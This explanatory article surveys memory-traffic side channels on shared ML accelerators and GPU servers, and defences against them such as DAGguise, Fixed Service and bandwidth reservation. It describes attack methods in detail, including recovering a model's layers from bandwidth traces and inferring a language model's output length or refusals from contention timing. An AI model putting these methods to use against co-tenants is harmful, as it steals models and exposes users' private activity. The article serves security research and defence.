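# Memory traffic shaping as a defence for shared machine-learning accelerators

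## What does memory traffic reveal about a model on a shared accelerator?

Memory traffic shaping is a defence for computers on which several customers' programs use the same memory. A traffic shaper, which may be hardware or software, delays some of a program's memory requests and adds fake ones so that the traffic follows a set pattern. An observer therefore sees the same pattern whatever the program is doing. The drawbacks are that fake requests take up bandwidth and real ones have to wait.

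Machine learning needs such a defence because cloud companies may rent the same accelerator hardware to several customers at once. Accelerators are chips used for neural-network arithmetic, such as neural processing units (NPUs), Google's TPUs and graphics processors (GPUs). One customer seldom keeps a large chip busy, so a provider may put several tenants on it, or put them on separate chips that draw on the same memory. The tenants don't trust each other, and the hardware stops them from reading each other's data but not from slowing each other down. These delays can act as a side channel, an unintended signal from which someone can infer a secret. The signal is unusually informative for a neural network because the network's demand for memory follows closely from its design.

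### From layers to bursts

A neural network is a sequence of layers, most of which multiply their input by a large table of learned numbers, the weights, and pass the result on. The weights of a whole network rarely fit on the chip, so they sit in external memory, usually DRAM, and the accelerator fetches them a piece at a time. A simple and much-studied example is VTA, an open-source accelerator design presented in *A Hardware-Software Blueprint for Flexible Deep Learning Specialization* (Moreau, Chen and colleagues, 2018). It is programmable so that it can keep up with changes in neural networks. One module of VTA loads a tile, a piece of a layer's data small enough to fit on the chip, into a scratchpad, a small on-chip memory that software manages. A second module does the arithmetic, and a third writes results back to DRAM. All three can run at once, with queues between them that make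 the arithmetic wait for its data. VTA shares the DRAM with the ordinary processor beside it, according to *Compilation and Execution of an Embeddable YOLO-NAS on the VTA* (2026).

*Obsidian* (Banerjee, Ramrakhyani and colleagues, 2024) explains that most such accelerators double-buffer their scratchpads. The arithmetic unit processes the tile in one buffer while the next tile loads into the other.

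A layer with 2,048 inputs, 2,048 outputs and one byte per weight has 4 MB of weights. If each buffer holds 512 KB, the accelerator loads the layer in eight tiles, producing eight bursts of memory traffic. A layer with half as many outputs produces four. Someone who knows the buffer size and counts eight bursts can infer, without seeing the weights, that they take up between 3.5 and 4 MB.

The spacing of the bursts also reveals whether arithmetic or memory limits a layer's speed. Suppose the memory delivers 400 MB a second, so that a tile takes about 1.3 milliseconds to arrive, and the arithmetic on each tile takes 4 milliseconds. Once the pipeline has filled, the memory is repeatedly busy for 1.3 milliseconds and then quiet for 2.7. This layer is compute-bound, meaning that arithmetic limits its speed. If the arithmetic took only half a millisecond per tile, the layer would be memory-bound,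 and its bursts would merge into roughly ten milliseconds of continuous traffic. The tiles would then be harder to count, but the total volume would still be 4 MB. The balance between arithmetic and memory traffic depends on the type of layer. A convolution, the standard operation in image recognition, applies the same weights at many positions in the picture and so does a lot of arithmetic per byte, whereas a fully connected layer handling one input uses each weight once.

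In real networks, a compiler chooses the tile shapes for each layer separately, looking for the fastest arrangement given the layer's height, width, channels and number of filters. Banerjee, Wei and colleagues (2021) argue in *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* that this helps the attacker, because there are finitely many ways to tile a layer and each has its own signature of bandwidth and running time. An attacker who assumes that the owner picked the fastest tiling can measure the candidates in advance on another copy of the hardware. The traffic still does not fully reveal the network's structure. For instance, the bandwidth does not change at the boundary between two identical consecutive layers.

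### Sharing in time and in space

How tenants share an accelerator affects what an outsider can observe. *SESAME* (Banerjee, Ramrakhyani and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two arrangements. When tenants share in time, they take turns using the whole accelerator. During a tenant's turn, an outsider can observe only the signals that leave the chip, chiefly its memory traffic. Afterwards, the next tenant may find old data in the scratchpad unless the hardware wipes it first. When tenants share in space, their models run side by side and can compete for the scratchpad, instruction queues and arithmetic units as well as memory bandwidth.

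Partitioning gives each tenant a fixed share of a resource, which prevents much of the on-chip competition. The Sesame prototype, a modified VTA, can host four tenants this way. A tenant with the chip to itself gets 2 MB of scratchpad for weights and 400 MB/s of memory bandwidth; a tenant with a quarter of it gets 512 KB and 100 MB/s. A smaller share forces smaller tiles, so a model's trace depends on how the provider has divided the chip. An attacker therefore has to know or guess the division.

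On large servers, tenants often share hardware outside the GPU itself. NVIDIA's multi-instance GPU feature (MIG) divides one GPU into partitions meant to be isolated from each other, yet *PAGE404* (2026) reports a side channel between tenants on different partitions, which arises when the hardware moves pages of data between the GPU and the host computer's memory. Giving each tenant a separate GPU does not guarantee isolation either. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) placed attacker and victim on separate GPUs in one server and found that the attacker could still detect the victim, because both GPUs reached the host's memory through the same controller.

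### How waiting gives information away

A memory controller queues requests from every program that uses the memory and sends commands over a shared bus to the DRAM chips. Each chip contains banks that can work in parallel. A bank stores its data in rows and can hold only one row open at a time, in a row buffer. A request for the open row is fast, but a request for any other row in that bank has to wait while the controller closes the open row and opens the requested one. In *DRAMA*, Pessl, Gruss and colleagues (2015) found that accesses taking between 180 and 216 cycles on a desktop processor were always hits on an open row. An ordinary program can time its own reads precisely enough to tell fast requests from slow ones.

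*DAGguise*, by Deutsch, Yang and colleagues, works through what an attacker can learn from memory traffic. The attacker repeatedly reads the same row of the same bank, waiting for each answer and then pausing for a fixed time before the next read. An undisturbed read takes *n* cycles.

- If the victim is silent, every read takes *n*.
- If the victim makes a request to a different bank, one of the attacker's reads takes *n* + Δ, where Δ is the short wait for the queue and the bus.
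- If the victim's request goes to the same bank and the same row, the attacker waits for it to finish, and the read takes 2*n*.
- If it goes to the same bank but another row, the read takes 2*n* + ε, where ε is the time needed to switch rows.

The attacker learns from the delays to its own requests alone that the victim made a request, when it did so, and something about where the request went. Joel Emer, one of the designers of DAGguise, compares this in MIT's *A security technique to fool would-be cyber attackers* to repeatedly trying a library door and noticing from a delay that it is already opening for someone else.

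The delays can reflect different aspects of the victim's memory use. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, the delays tracked the number of distinct memory pages the victim touched more closely than the number of bytes it moved.

### Who can observe the traffic

Of the three attacker positions that matter here, the co-tenant's is the weakest but also the most worrying, because it requires only a rented share of the machine. A co-tenant cannot see the victim's requests, so it times its own, as in the example above, or measures the drop in its own bandwidth whenever the victim loads a tile.

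The cloud operator, or anyone who has taken over the operator's software, can read traffic counters. Providers routinely collect traffic statistics for each tenant to balance load and control congestion, and Banerjee and colleagues point out that a malicious operator could take fine-grained readings at the last-level cache, the accelerator's own transfer engine or the DRAM controller. Their prototype read a byte counter 250,000 times a second. Commercial tools offer coarser readings. NVIDIA provides a counter for the fraction of cycles in which a GPU's memory is carrying traffic, and its *GPU Profiling Metrics* describes how operators can break such figures down by GPU and by workload. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) note in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* that one of NVIDIA's monitoring interfaces needs at least 100 milliseconds between samples. The layer in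 the worked example would finish in about a third of that time, so all eight of its bursts would be averaged into one reading. Routine monitoring therefore probably reveals when a model is busy and how heavily it uses memory but not much about individual layers, though an operator with special-purpose counters could learn more about them.

NVIDIA's H100 GPUs disable all performance counters in confidential mode, so the counters can't be used to observe memory traffic. A co-tenant can still infer memory traffic from timing measurements alone.

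Someone with physical access can also probe the memory bus. Pessl and colleagues did so with an oscilloscope and a probe on the pins of a memory slot, though they wanted to work out how the processor lays out addresses. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) assumes an observer who snoops on the bus of an image-recognition accelerator. Such an observer sees each request directly, including its address if nothing hides it. Whether a defence should cover physical probing depends partly on where the hardware is kept. Deutsch and colleagues leave it out of their threat model because it requires possession of the machine. That is reasonable for a guarded data centre but less so for a camera or a car, where the model may be running on a device that an untrusted person owns, as Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues observe in *SoK* (2024).

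### Contention and fingerprinting

In a contention attack, a tenant times its own requests to learn when a victim is using the same resource. In a fingerprinting attack, someone matches an observed trace to known traces to identify a model, a layer or an activity. A single attack can easily be both, since the attacker can use contention to get a trace and fingerprinting to interpret it, though writers sometimes list the two as rival techniques.

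*Understanding and Mitigating Covert and Side Channel Vulnerabilities Introduced by RowHammer Defenses* (Bostancı, Canpolat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack from outside machine learning that combines contention with fingerprinting. Some DRAM chips pause to refresh rows that heavy use of a neighbouring row might corrupt. In a simulated system, an attacker timed its own memory accesses to detect the pauses that a web browser caused, which is contention, then gave the pattern to a trained classifier to guess the website, which is fingerprinting. Either can occur alone. An operator who feeds counter readings to a classifier is fingerprinting without contention. Song and colleagues used contention to measure how long a language model spent answering, then converted that time into a length using a calibration curve, with no library of traces.

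The choice of defence depends on whether an attacker measures contention or records the memory trace directly. Giving each tenant fixed slots of memory time defeats the contention attack, because one tenant's requests no longer delay another's. An operator's counters can still record which slots the victim actually used, whereas a shaper alters the trace itself.

### Why encryption is not enough

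Secure accelerators encrypt the data they keep in external memory, but encryption doesn't hide the pattern of traffic. An encrypted 512 KB tile is still 512 KB, and it crosses the same bus at the same moment and occupies the same banks. Integrity checks, which detect tampering, add some requests because the accelerator must fetch stored hashes along with the data.

Encrypting addresses as well as data removes a valuable clue. A layer writes its output to memory and the next layer reads it back from the same place, so an observer who can see addresses can find the boundary between layers by looking for reads that follow writes to the same address. Earlier attacks relied on this. Banerjee and colleagues, however, assumed that both data and addresses were encrypted, and their attack still recovered much of a model's structure from the amount of traffic over time. A co-tenant never looks at the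 victim's data or addresses, so hiding them does not hinder it.

Leaking the dimensions of a model's layers can harm its owner even though the weights stay secret, because it makes the model easier to copy. An attacker can build an untrained network of the same shape, send the real model many queries, and train the copy on the answers until it is about as accurate. The attacker can then use the copy to test inputs designed to fool the original. Banerjee and colleagues consider the architecture worth protecting but rank its loss as less serious than that of the weights, which seems right. Many tenants run openly published models, whose architecture is already public.

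Memory traffic may still reveal private information about those tenants. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a longer answer produces a longer run of traffic. Song and colleagues used the length of that run to estimate how much a model had written and, for models whose refusals are short, whether it had declined to answer. In 2020, Banerjee and colleagues classed memory bandwidth as a threat to private models but not to private inputs. This was reasonable for the image classifiers they studied, which do essentially the same work for every picture.

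## How do attackers recover a model or a user's activity from memory traffic?

The earliest attacks on neural-network accelerators tried to recover the model's structure by observing memory addresses. In 2018, researchers worked out the structure of image-recognition networks from an accelerator's address bus. They identified the boundaries between layers from reads that followed writes to the same address, then used the volumes read and written to work out the sizes of each layer's input, output and weights. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) describes the attack as working on encrypted models too.

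Those sizes don't fully determine a layer's structure, because different filter widths and step sizes can produce the same output size from the same input size. But each layer's output has to fit the next layer's input, which rules out most combinations. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, 24 possible structures remained. An attacker can train each of them briefly and keep the most accurate. Links that skip over layers are also visible in the traffic, because the accelerator reads back data that it wrote several layers earlier. Some accelerators save bandwidth by not storing zeros, and on those the number of bytes written also revealed information about the weights.

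### From accelerators to GPUs

GPUs make it harder to recover a model from memory traffic. The software splits one convolution into ten or more kernels, the small programs that a GPU runs one after another, and a whole network runs as 65 to 1,500 kernels. Caches also absorb some of the traffic before it reaches the bus. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2019), published in 2020 as DeepSniffer, addresses this problem. The attacker has physical access to a device and sees addresses and timing but no data. For each kernel, the attacker records its duration, the bytes it reads and writes, and how many kernels earlier its inputs were produced.

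Classifying each kernel on its own got about 30% of them wrong. Hu and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from speech recognition, where the rest of a sentence often helps correct a misheard word. The layers of a neural network also tend to follow a predictable order. A convolution usually comes before an activation function, and designers seldom put two purely linear layers in a row. They trained the recogniser on randomly generated networks, so the attacker did not need to know what family of model the device was running.

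Hu and colleagues measured the attack's error as the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct its predicted layer sequence, divided by the true number of layers. The error was 0.017 for VGG-19, 0.040 for ResNet-34 and 0.132 for NASNet, whose layers are connected in a more complex way. In ResNet-34, the recogniser identified the convolutions correctly but missed some small layers and added others that did not exist. Images designed to make the victim give a particular wrong answer succeeded 75.9% of the time when the attacker used the recovered structure, against 14.6% to 25.5% when the attacker had to guess at an architecture.

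The attack also tolerated noise fairly well. Random errors of 30% in the read and write volumes raised the average error on test networks from about 0.08 to 0.16, which suggests that slightly blurring the traffic is a weak defence. Hu and colleagues used NVIDIA's profiling tool on a K40 GPU instead of tapping a real bus, so their results show how much the trace reveals but not how hard it is to collect.

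An attacker can sometimes learn a layer's dimensions without any access to the memory bus. *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) describes an attack on networks running on ordinary processors, where mathematical libraries multiply large matrices in blocks sized to fit the cache. A program on the same processor chip can detect through the shared cache when the victim starts a new block. The attacker can work out the matrix dimensions by counting the blocks, because the block size is public or easy to work out. For one VGG network, the attack cut the number of possible architectures from more than 10<sup>35</sup> to 16.

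### Recovering layers from bandwidth alone

Banerjee and colleagues studied an attacker who sees only how many bytes move over time, without their addresses. They ran the VTA accelerator at 100 MHz on a small board with an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. They put a byte counter in the unit that fetches data from DRAM and read it 250,000 times a second, or once every 400 clock cycles. At that rate, the tile in the earlier worked example, which takes 1.3 milliseconds to arrive, would span more than 300 readings. The counter ignored writes because a model's weights don't change during use.

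The attack targeted six image classifiers: AlexNet, two VGG networks and three ResNets. It first looks for the boundaries between layers and then tries to identify each layer.

To find layer boundaries, the attacker slides a window along the trace and describes each stretch by its total bytes, the median, peak and variability of its bandwidth, and a wavelet transform, which picks out sudden changes. A clustering algorithm groups similar stretches, and a change of group from one stretch to the next suggests a boundary. The attacker then removes some false alarms by checking the candidates against running times measured beforehand for every possible layer.

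Banerjee and colleagues scored the detector by precision (the share of claimed boundaries that were real) and recall (the share of real boundaries it found). The table gives their results for all boundaries, followed by the accuracy of the second stage. The last two columns are for an attacker who already knows exactly where each layer begins and ends.

| Network | Layer boundaries | Precision | Recall | Layers identified from running time alone | Layers identified from bandwidth trace |
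|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-11 | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 11 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 95.8% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | 23 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 89.6% | 100% |
| ResNet-34 | 36 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 85.1% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 52 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 82.4% | 87.7% |

The detector made no errors on the three shallower networks but was much less accurate on the ResNets. Its precision on ResNet-50 was 0.33, meaning it reported about 105 false boundaries along with the 52 real ones. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this to the ResNets' very short layers, which their window was too wide to separate. They left the tuning for later, so a better-tuned attack would probably be more accurate.

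The recall figures are harder to interpret, because a recall of 1.00 on every network does not fit with the same paper's report that the detector found 73.9% of boundaries overall. Some of those boundaries also lie between identical layers, where the bandwidth doesn't change, so I would not rely on the ResNet recall figures. The precision figures matter more later, since Banerjee and colleagues judge their shaper mainly by how far it lowers them.

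In the second stage, the best classifier, a small neural network, identified 95.3% of layers across the six networks when given the true boundaries. It used wavelet data as well as simpler statistics; without the wavelets it reached 93.4%. Running time alone identified 82.6% of layers, including every layer of AlexNet and VGG-11, because no two layers within either network take the same time. The 82.6% seems low, since the scores for the separate networks average about 87% when weighted by their number of layers. With either figure, the shape of the traffic adds only 8 to 13 percentage points to the accuracy from running time alone. A defence that evened out the bandwidth within each layer but let the attacker see where layers start and stop would therefore protect these models poorly.

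Banerjee and colleagues report results for the second stage only on traces split correctly at layer boundaries, so their results don't show how much of a ResNet-50 the complete attack would recover. A false boundary would give the classifier only part of a layer. They also recover only the architecture and leave copying the model to previously published methods.

The experiment also favoured the attacker in other ways. The victim always used the fastest tiling, and the attacker had profiled every possible layer in advance. Most importantly, the attacker was a malicious cloud operator reading an exact byte counter. Banerjee and colleagues argue that a co-tenant could get a similar trace by measuring drops in its own bandwidth, because each drop is proportional to the size of the victim's request. This is plausible, but they did not demonstrate it, and a co-tenant's measurements would almost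 certainly be noisier than the counter's.

### Timing a victim on another GPU

Song and colleagues demonstrated an attack by an ordinary tenant, though on GPU servers and with a less ambitious goal than recovering a model's layers. The attacker reserves a block of the host computer's memory for its own GPU and reads from it repeatedly, timing the reads with the GPU's clock. On one server, an undisturbed read took 845 nanoseconds. When a victim on another GPU writes to host memory through the same memory controller, the attacker's reads slow down.

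Address translation probably explains why the slowdown depends on how many pages the victim touches. A GPU's requests to host memory pass through an IOMMU, a unit that translates the device's addresses into physical ones and restricts which memory the device can access. The IOMMU caches recent translations, so it can reuse them when the victim keeps writing to the same few pages. When the victim spreads its writes over many pages, the IOMMU has to keep looking up new translations in tables stored in host memory, and those lookups compete with the attacker's reads.

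Several controlled tests support this account:

- With the victim writing at a steady 4 GB/s, a small region of memory left the attacker's reads close to their idle speed, while a large region slowed them by 80 nanoseconds. The effect levelled off at about 24 MiB.
- Switching the IOMMU off removed the signal, and switching it back on restored it.
- A victim on the same memory controller slowed the reads by 336 nanoseconds, and a victim on a different controller by only 0.3.

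Song and colleagues never observed the table lookups directly, and switching off an IOMMU may change other things about the path to memory. Still, their test results are consistent with each other. Given these results, holding a victim's bandwidth constant would not necessarily close this channel.

Only writes to host memory produce the strong signal, so the exposed victims are models too large for their GPU's memory. The operator keeps part of such a model in host memory, and the GPU sends intermediate results back and forth. One such victim read about 8 GB/s from host memory and wrote about 1 GB/s. It slowed the attacker's reads by around 6 nanoseconds, on a baseline of 872 nanoseconds, so the attacker had to pool half a second of readings at a time to tell whether the victim was active.

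#### Output length

The attacker's reads stay slow while a model is writing an answer. The attacker converts the duration of the slowdown into a number of tokens, using a curve fitted to an earlier run of the model. Song and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.99 between estimated and true lengths, where 1 would mean that the attacker had ranked every answer correctly by length. Across five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the correlation ranged from 0.95 to 0.998.

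In those experiments the researchers set the length of each answer. When answers were allowed to end naturally, up to a limit of 256 tokens, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. This is a better guide to real use, although about two thirds of the answers still reached the limit. On the easier task of sorting answers into short, medium and long, the method did no better on most models than a crude measure of the victim's activity.

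All of these correlations also leave out the runs in which the attack failed. The attacker has to split a continuous trace into separate answers, and this failed on three of nine fresh runs of the larger models. The idle read time can drift by hundreds of nanoseconds within a minute, far more than the signal, and the detector then merged several answers into one or broke single answers into pieces. It also merged requests a second or less apart. When two answers were generated at once, as would often happen on a busy service, the detector picked out only two stretches of activity in sixty requests.

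The signal is too faint to detect unless the host's memory is also under load. An attacker can create that load, though an operator could notice the extra resource use. In one test, adding the load raised detection from none of thirty time windows to all thirty.

#### Refusals

The same timing can reveal a refusal if the model's refusals are short. The highest balanced accuracy was 0.955, on 44 prompts to the smallest model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on refusals and on answers, so guessing scores 0.5.

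The result was weaker on other models. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, two runs gave 0.65 and 0.82 and the third failed. On Llama-3.1-8B, two of three runs failed and the other was no better than chance. Mistral-7B refused only 2 of 22 prompts meant to provoke a refusal and answered the rest at full length, so the attacker had nothing to detect. Users of some models do face a privacy risk, but 0.955 is close to a best case for the attacker.

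#### A production server that did not leak

Song and colleagues also looked for a leak in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, combined with LMCache, which moves a model's key-value cache to host memory. This cache stores intermediate results for the text so far, so the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. They tested four set-ups, including one with 48 concurrent requests and writes peaking at 8.47 GB/s. In all four, the attacker scored between 0.495 and 0.497 at telling an active victim from an idle one, where 0.5 is chance.

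This is probably because the software writes in bursts of about 16 milliseconds with long gaps between them. In a separate test with artificial traffic, Song and colleagues found no leak below an average of roughly 2 GB/s. A different serving program, SGLang, wrote a steady 6 GB/s when it kept part of a model's weights in host memory, and the attack recovered output length with a correlation of 0.996. The two programs ran on different servers, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a tenant's exposure depends more on how the operator has set up the memory than on which model the tenant runs.

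### Other leaks between GPU tenants

In 2025 and 2026, researchers found leaks in several more shared parts of GPU systems. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) studied NVLink, the fast connection between NVIDIA GPUs. A spy on one GPU could tell which of 18 applications, including deep-learning models, was running on another, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of up to 97.78%. The researchers could also tell which 3D character a victim was rendering in a separate virtual machine on Google's cloud. That attack used traffic counters, which the attacker exposed by installing an older driver on its own machine. Because it did not rely on contention, an operator could stop it by restricting the counters, without shaping traffic. Zhang and colleagues used P100 and V100 GPUs and did not test newer versions of NVLink.

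*PAGE404* attacks much newer hardware, NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a processor and a GPU in one module. The GH200 counts how often the GPU reads each region of the processor's memory and moves the busiest pages closer to the GPU. Tenants on separate partitions share both the counters and the driver that moves the pages, so a spy can measure how long its own pages take to move. These timings identified language models with an accuracy of around 90% or more, and gave the number of tokens a model had processed to within 4.6 on average. NVIDIA replied that the leak was coarse-grained and not a security issue. The leak is coarse for an attacker who wants a model's weights, but less so for one who wants the length of a user's prompt.

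*Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (Han and Talbot, 2026) examines the unit that handles almost every memory instruction in a GPU core. Two colluding programs sharing a core could use this unit to pass 20 million bits a second on a V100 and 44 million on an H100, compared with 20 to 50 bits a second over the channel that Song and colleagues found between separate GPUs. One program could also slow another's matrix multiplication on the same core by up to 750 times. Han and Talbot did not try to identify models this way. A shaper at the memory controller would not stop such an attack, because the contention they measured arises inside the core, before any request reaches external memory.

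## How can a shaper make memory traffic independent of the secret?

A shaper sits between a protected tenant and the memory controller, so all of the tenant's requests have to pass through it. It sends them on according to a target pattern, a sequence of requests that does not depend on the secret. DAGguise, the shaper that Deutsch and colleagues designed for ordinary processors in 2022, works like this:

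1. A request that misses the processor's caches arrives with a tag showing which tenant sent it. The shaper puts a protected tenant's requests in a private queue, while unprotected tenants' requests go straight to the memory controller.
2. When the target pattern has a request due, the pattern also gives its type: which bank it goes to, and whether it is a read or a write.
3. The shaper searches the private queue for a waiting request of that type and sends it if there is one.
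4. Otherwise the shaper sends a fake request to a random address in the same bank.
5. All other requests stay in the queue until the pattern has a slot for them.

If the tenant makes too few requests, the shaper fills the gaps with fake ones. If it makes too many, its queue fills up and it has to wait. Nobody else can detect the full queue, because no other tenant uses it.

Deutsch and colleagues illustrate the loop with a victim that holds a one-bit secret. The memory takes 100 cycles to answer each request. The victim makes its next request 100 cycles after each answer if the bit is 0, and 200 cycles after if the bit is 1. The target pattern has a request 150 cycles after each answer, or one every 250 cycles.

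| Cycle | Victim with bit 0 | Victim with bit 1 | Memory controller receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1st real request | 1st real request | a request |
| 250 | 2nd real request, 50 cycles late | fake request | a request |
| 500 | 3rd real request, 50 cycles late | 2nd real request, 200 cycles late | a request |
| 750 | 4th real request, 50 cycles late | fake request | a request |
| 1,000 | 5th real request, 50 cycles late | 3rd real request, 200 cycles late | a request |

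The memory controller receives the same traffic in both cases, so a co-tenant competing for memory experiences the same delays. Shaping slows the slower victim more, even though it makes requests less often. Its requests would be 300 cycles apart without the shaper but are 500 apart with it, because each one arrives 50 cycles after a slot has passed. The faster victim's interval rises only from 200 cycles to 250. A perfectly secure target pattern can therefore still suit a program badly.

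### Indistinguishability

To prove that a shaper works for every victim, Deutsch and colleagues model the shaper and the memory controller together as one machine. Its inputs are the victim's requests and the attacker's requests, and its outputs are the responses each of them receives. A trace records, for every clock cycle, whether there was a request or a response and which bank it involved.

Write R(*V*, *A*) for the trace of answers that the attacker receives when the victim's requests are *V* and the attacker's own are *A*, with the machine starting from a reset. The machine has indistinguishability if, however long it runs,

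R(*V*, *A*) = R(*V′*, *A*) for all victim traces *V* and *V′* and every attacker trace *A*.

In their slides, Deutsch and colleagues show this as a table with a row for each thing the attacker might do and a column for each thing the victim might do. All the entries in a row have to match, but they can differ between rows, since an attacker who sends more requests will see different delays.

This standard requires the two traces to be equal, whereas a weaker one might require only that they be hard to tell apart. Because the traces are equal, an attacker gains nothing by repeating the measurement and averaging, which is how Song and colleagues found a 6-nanosecond signal under much larger noise.

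It also covers an attacker who chooses each request after seeing the previous answers. The attacker's first request can't depend on the victim, so the first answer is the same for both victims. The second request is then also the same, and so on through the run.

The definition does not constrain speed, so a shaper that never sent a real request would satisfy it. It also does not restrict the responses the victim receives, which may arrive at quite different times for different secrets.

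More importantly for shared accelerators, the only observer in the definition is a co-tenant timing its own requests. An operator with a traffic counter, or someone with a probe on the memory bus, observes the shaper's output directly. To hide the secret from them, the output has to look the same for every secret, even in features the co-tenant can't detect. DAGguise does not quite meet this stronger condition. To save energy, its memory controller reserves the time for a fake request without accessing the DRAM. A co-tenant can't tell the difference, but a probe on the bus could probably detect the missing accesses.

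### What the target pattern has to fix

Any property of a request that changes another tenant's delays has to be part of the target pattern. For ordinary DRAM there are several:

- The time of each request matters, and so does the total number.
- Larger transfers occupy the bus for longer. Processors avoid this problem because they fetch memory in cache lines of one size, typically 64 bytes. Accelerators make transfers of different sizes, so Banerjee and colleagues had to split and pad them for their constant-rate shaper.
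- The order of the requests matters as well as the mix. An attacker can tell a short gap followed by a long one from a long gap followed by a short one.
- Reads and writes cause different delays, because the memory needs time to switch between them. In the DDR3 memory that Shafiee, Gundu and colleagues modelled for *Avoiding Information Leakage in the Memory Controller with Fixed Service Policies* (2015), a read can follow another read to the same group of chips after 4 cycles but has to wait 15 cycles after a write.
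- The bank and the row matter, since both affect how long another tenant's request has to wait.

DAGguise closes each row immediately after use, so every request has to open its row again. This loses the speed of reading several items from an open row. In simulations by Gundu, Sreekumar and colleagues (*Memory Bandwidth Reservation in the Cloud to Avoid Information Leakage*, 2014), closing rows early slowed ordinary programs by 2.7% on average. An accelerator that reads large tiles from consecutive addresses might slow down more. Deutsch and colleagues suggest that the pattern could instead specify which requests should find their row open, but they left this for later work. The shaper would have to send a fake request whenever the pattern called for an open row and the victim needed a different one.

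The list depends on what hardware the tenants share. On the GPU servers that Song and colleagues attacked, delays also depended on the number of distinct memory pages the victim touched. None of the processor designs described here includes that number in its pattern.

### Taking turns

The simplest way to make one tenant's delays independent of another's is to stop the tenants from competing for memory. Wang, Ferraiuolo and Suh (2014), in *Timing channel protection for a shared memory controller*, gave each tenant its own queue and fixed turns at using the memory. This design, called temporal partitioning, does not shape traffic. If a tenant has nothing to send during its turn, the memory sits idle.

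A request that starts late in one turn could still be running when the next begins and delay the next tenant. The controller therefore stops accepting requests some time before the turn ends. With the suggested turn of 96 nanoseconds, this dead time is about 65 nanoseconds, leaving about 31 nanoseconds in which a tenant can start a request. Giving every tenant its own banks cuts the dead time to 12 nanoseconds.

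Waiting for a turn slows programs even more than the dead time does. With eight tenants, seven requests in eight arrive during another tenant's turn. Gundu and colleagues' formula gives those requests an average extra wait of 336 nanoseconds. In their eight-core simulations, dead time alone slowed programs by 22% and taking turns alone by 64%. The complete scheme was 74% slower than unprotected memory, or 61% slower with separate banks.

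Wang and colleagues had reported small overheads for the same scheme. Gundu and colleagues mostly simulated programs that use memory heavily, and they were also arguing for their own design, so 61% is probably towards the high end. In *Lattice priority scheduling* (2016), Ferraiuolo, Wang and colleagues, some of whom had designed temporal partitioning, reported an average improvement of over 30% on earlier schemes.

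#### Bandwidth reservation

Gundu and colleagues proposed an alternative that lets tenants' requests mix freely, as long as each tenant uses exactly its share of the bus in every time window. The controller adds fake requests for a tenant that has used too little and holds back the requests of a tenant that has used too much. With windows of 8,192 cycles, the slowdown was under 1%.

The scheme's overhead is low mostly because it fixes only the number of requests in a window, not their times or banks. If a tenant makes a few requests early in the window, the controller may have to fit all the fake ones in at the end, and an attacker could notice the bunching. Gundu and colleagues suggest overlapping the windows to reduce this. They also argue that any leaked information would be of little use, but they did not measure the leak. In the simulations behind the 1% figure, the windows did not overlap,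 and the controller idled instead of sending fake requests.

#### Fixed Service

A year later several of the same researchers published Fixed Service, which does fix the details. Every tenant gets one request slot every *Q* cycles. If a tenant has no request ready, the controller sends a fake one. Every request opens a closed row, does one read or write, and closes the row. Fixed Service therefore combines partitioning, since each tenant has its own slots, with shaping, since each tenant's traffic looks the same whatever the tenant is doing.

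Shafiee and colleagues wanted *Q* to be as small as possible without any two requests colliding. In the simplest case, every tenant has its own rank, a group of DRAM chips that work together. Moving one cache line takes 4 cycles on the data bus and switching ranks takes 2 more, so slots must be at least 6 cycles apart.

Each request also needs two commands, one to open the row and another to read or write it. These go out 22 and 11 cycles before the data moves for a read, and 16 and 5 cycles before for a write. The command bus carries only one command per cycle, so commands from different slots must never fall in the same cycle, whatever the mix of reads and writes. The four lead times differ from each other by 5, 6, 11 or 17 cycles, so commands can collide if any of these differences is a multiple of the slot spacing.

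A spacing of 6 cycles therefore fails, because the command that opens a row for a write would coincide with the command that opens a row for a read one slot later. A spacing of 7 works because none of the four gaps is a multiple of 7. The data bus is then busy for 4 of every 7 cycles, or 57% of the time. With eight tenants, each gets a slot every 56 cycles.

Sharing ranks or banks makes the schedule slower, because two tenants might then request different rows of the same bank. In the worst case the controller has to leave 43 cycles between their requests, and the bus is busy only 9% of the time. Shafiee and colleagues recover some of the lost bandwidth by dividing the banks into three groups and rotating through them, so that consecutive slots use different groups. Slots can then be 15 cycles apart, because two tenants that might use the same bank are always three slots apart, and the resulting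 45 cycles are just more than the 43 required.

The table shows how fast programs ran in their simulations of eight tenants, with unprotected memory scoring 1.

| Scheme | What each tenant has to itself | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed Service | a rank | 0.73 |
| Fixed Service, with reads moved ahead of writes | some banks | 0.48 |
| Temporal partitioning | some banks | 0.43 |
| Fixed Service, with rotating bank groups | nothing | 0.40 |
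| Temporal partitioning | nothing | 0.20 |

Separating the tenants' data helped more than the choice of scheduling scheme, but it requires the provider to allocate memory in large fixed portions and to move data when tenants come and go.

To test security, Shafiee and colleagues timed one program running alongside seven idle neighbours, then alongside seven that used memory heavily. On unprotected memory, the program's progress differed visibly between the two cases. Under Fixed Service, the two progress curves coincided exactly.

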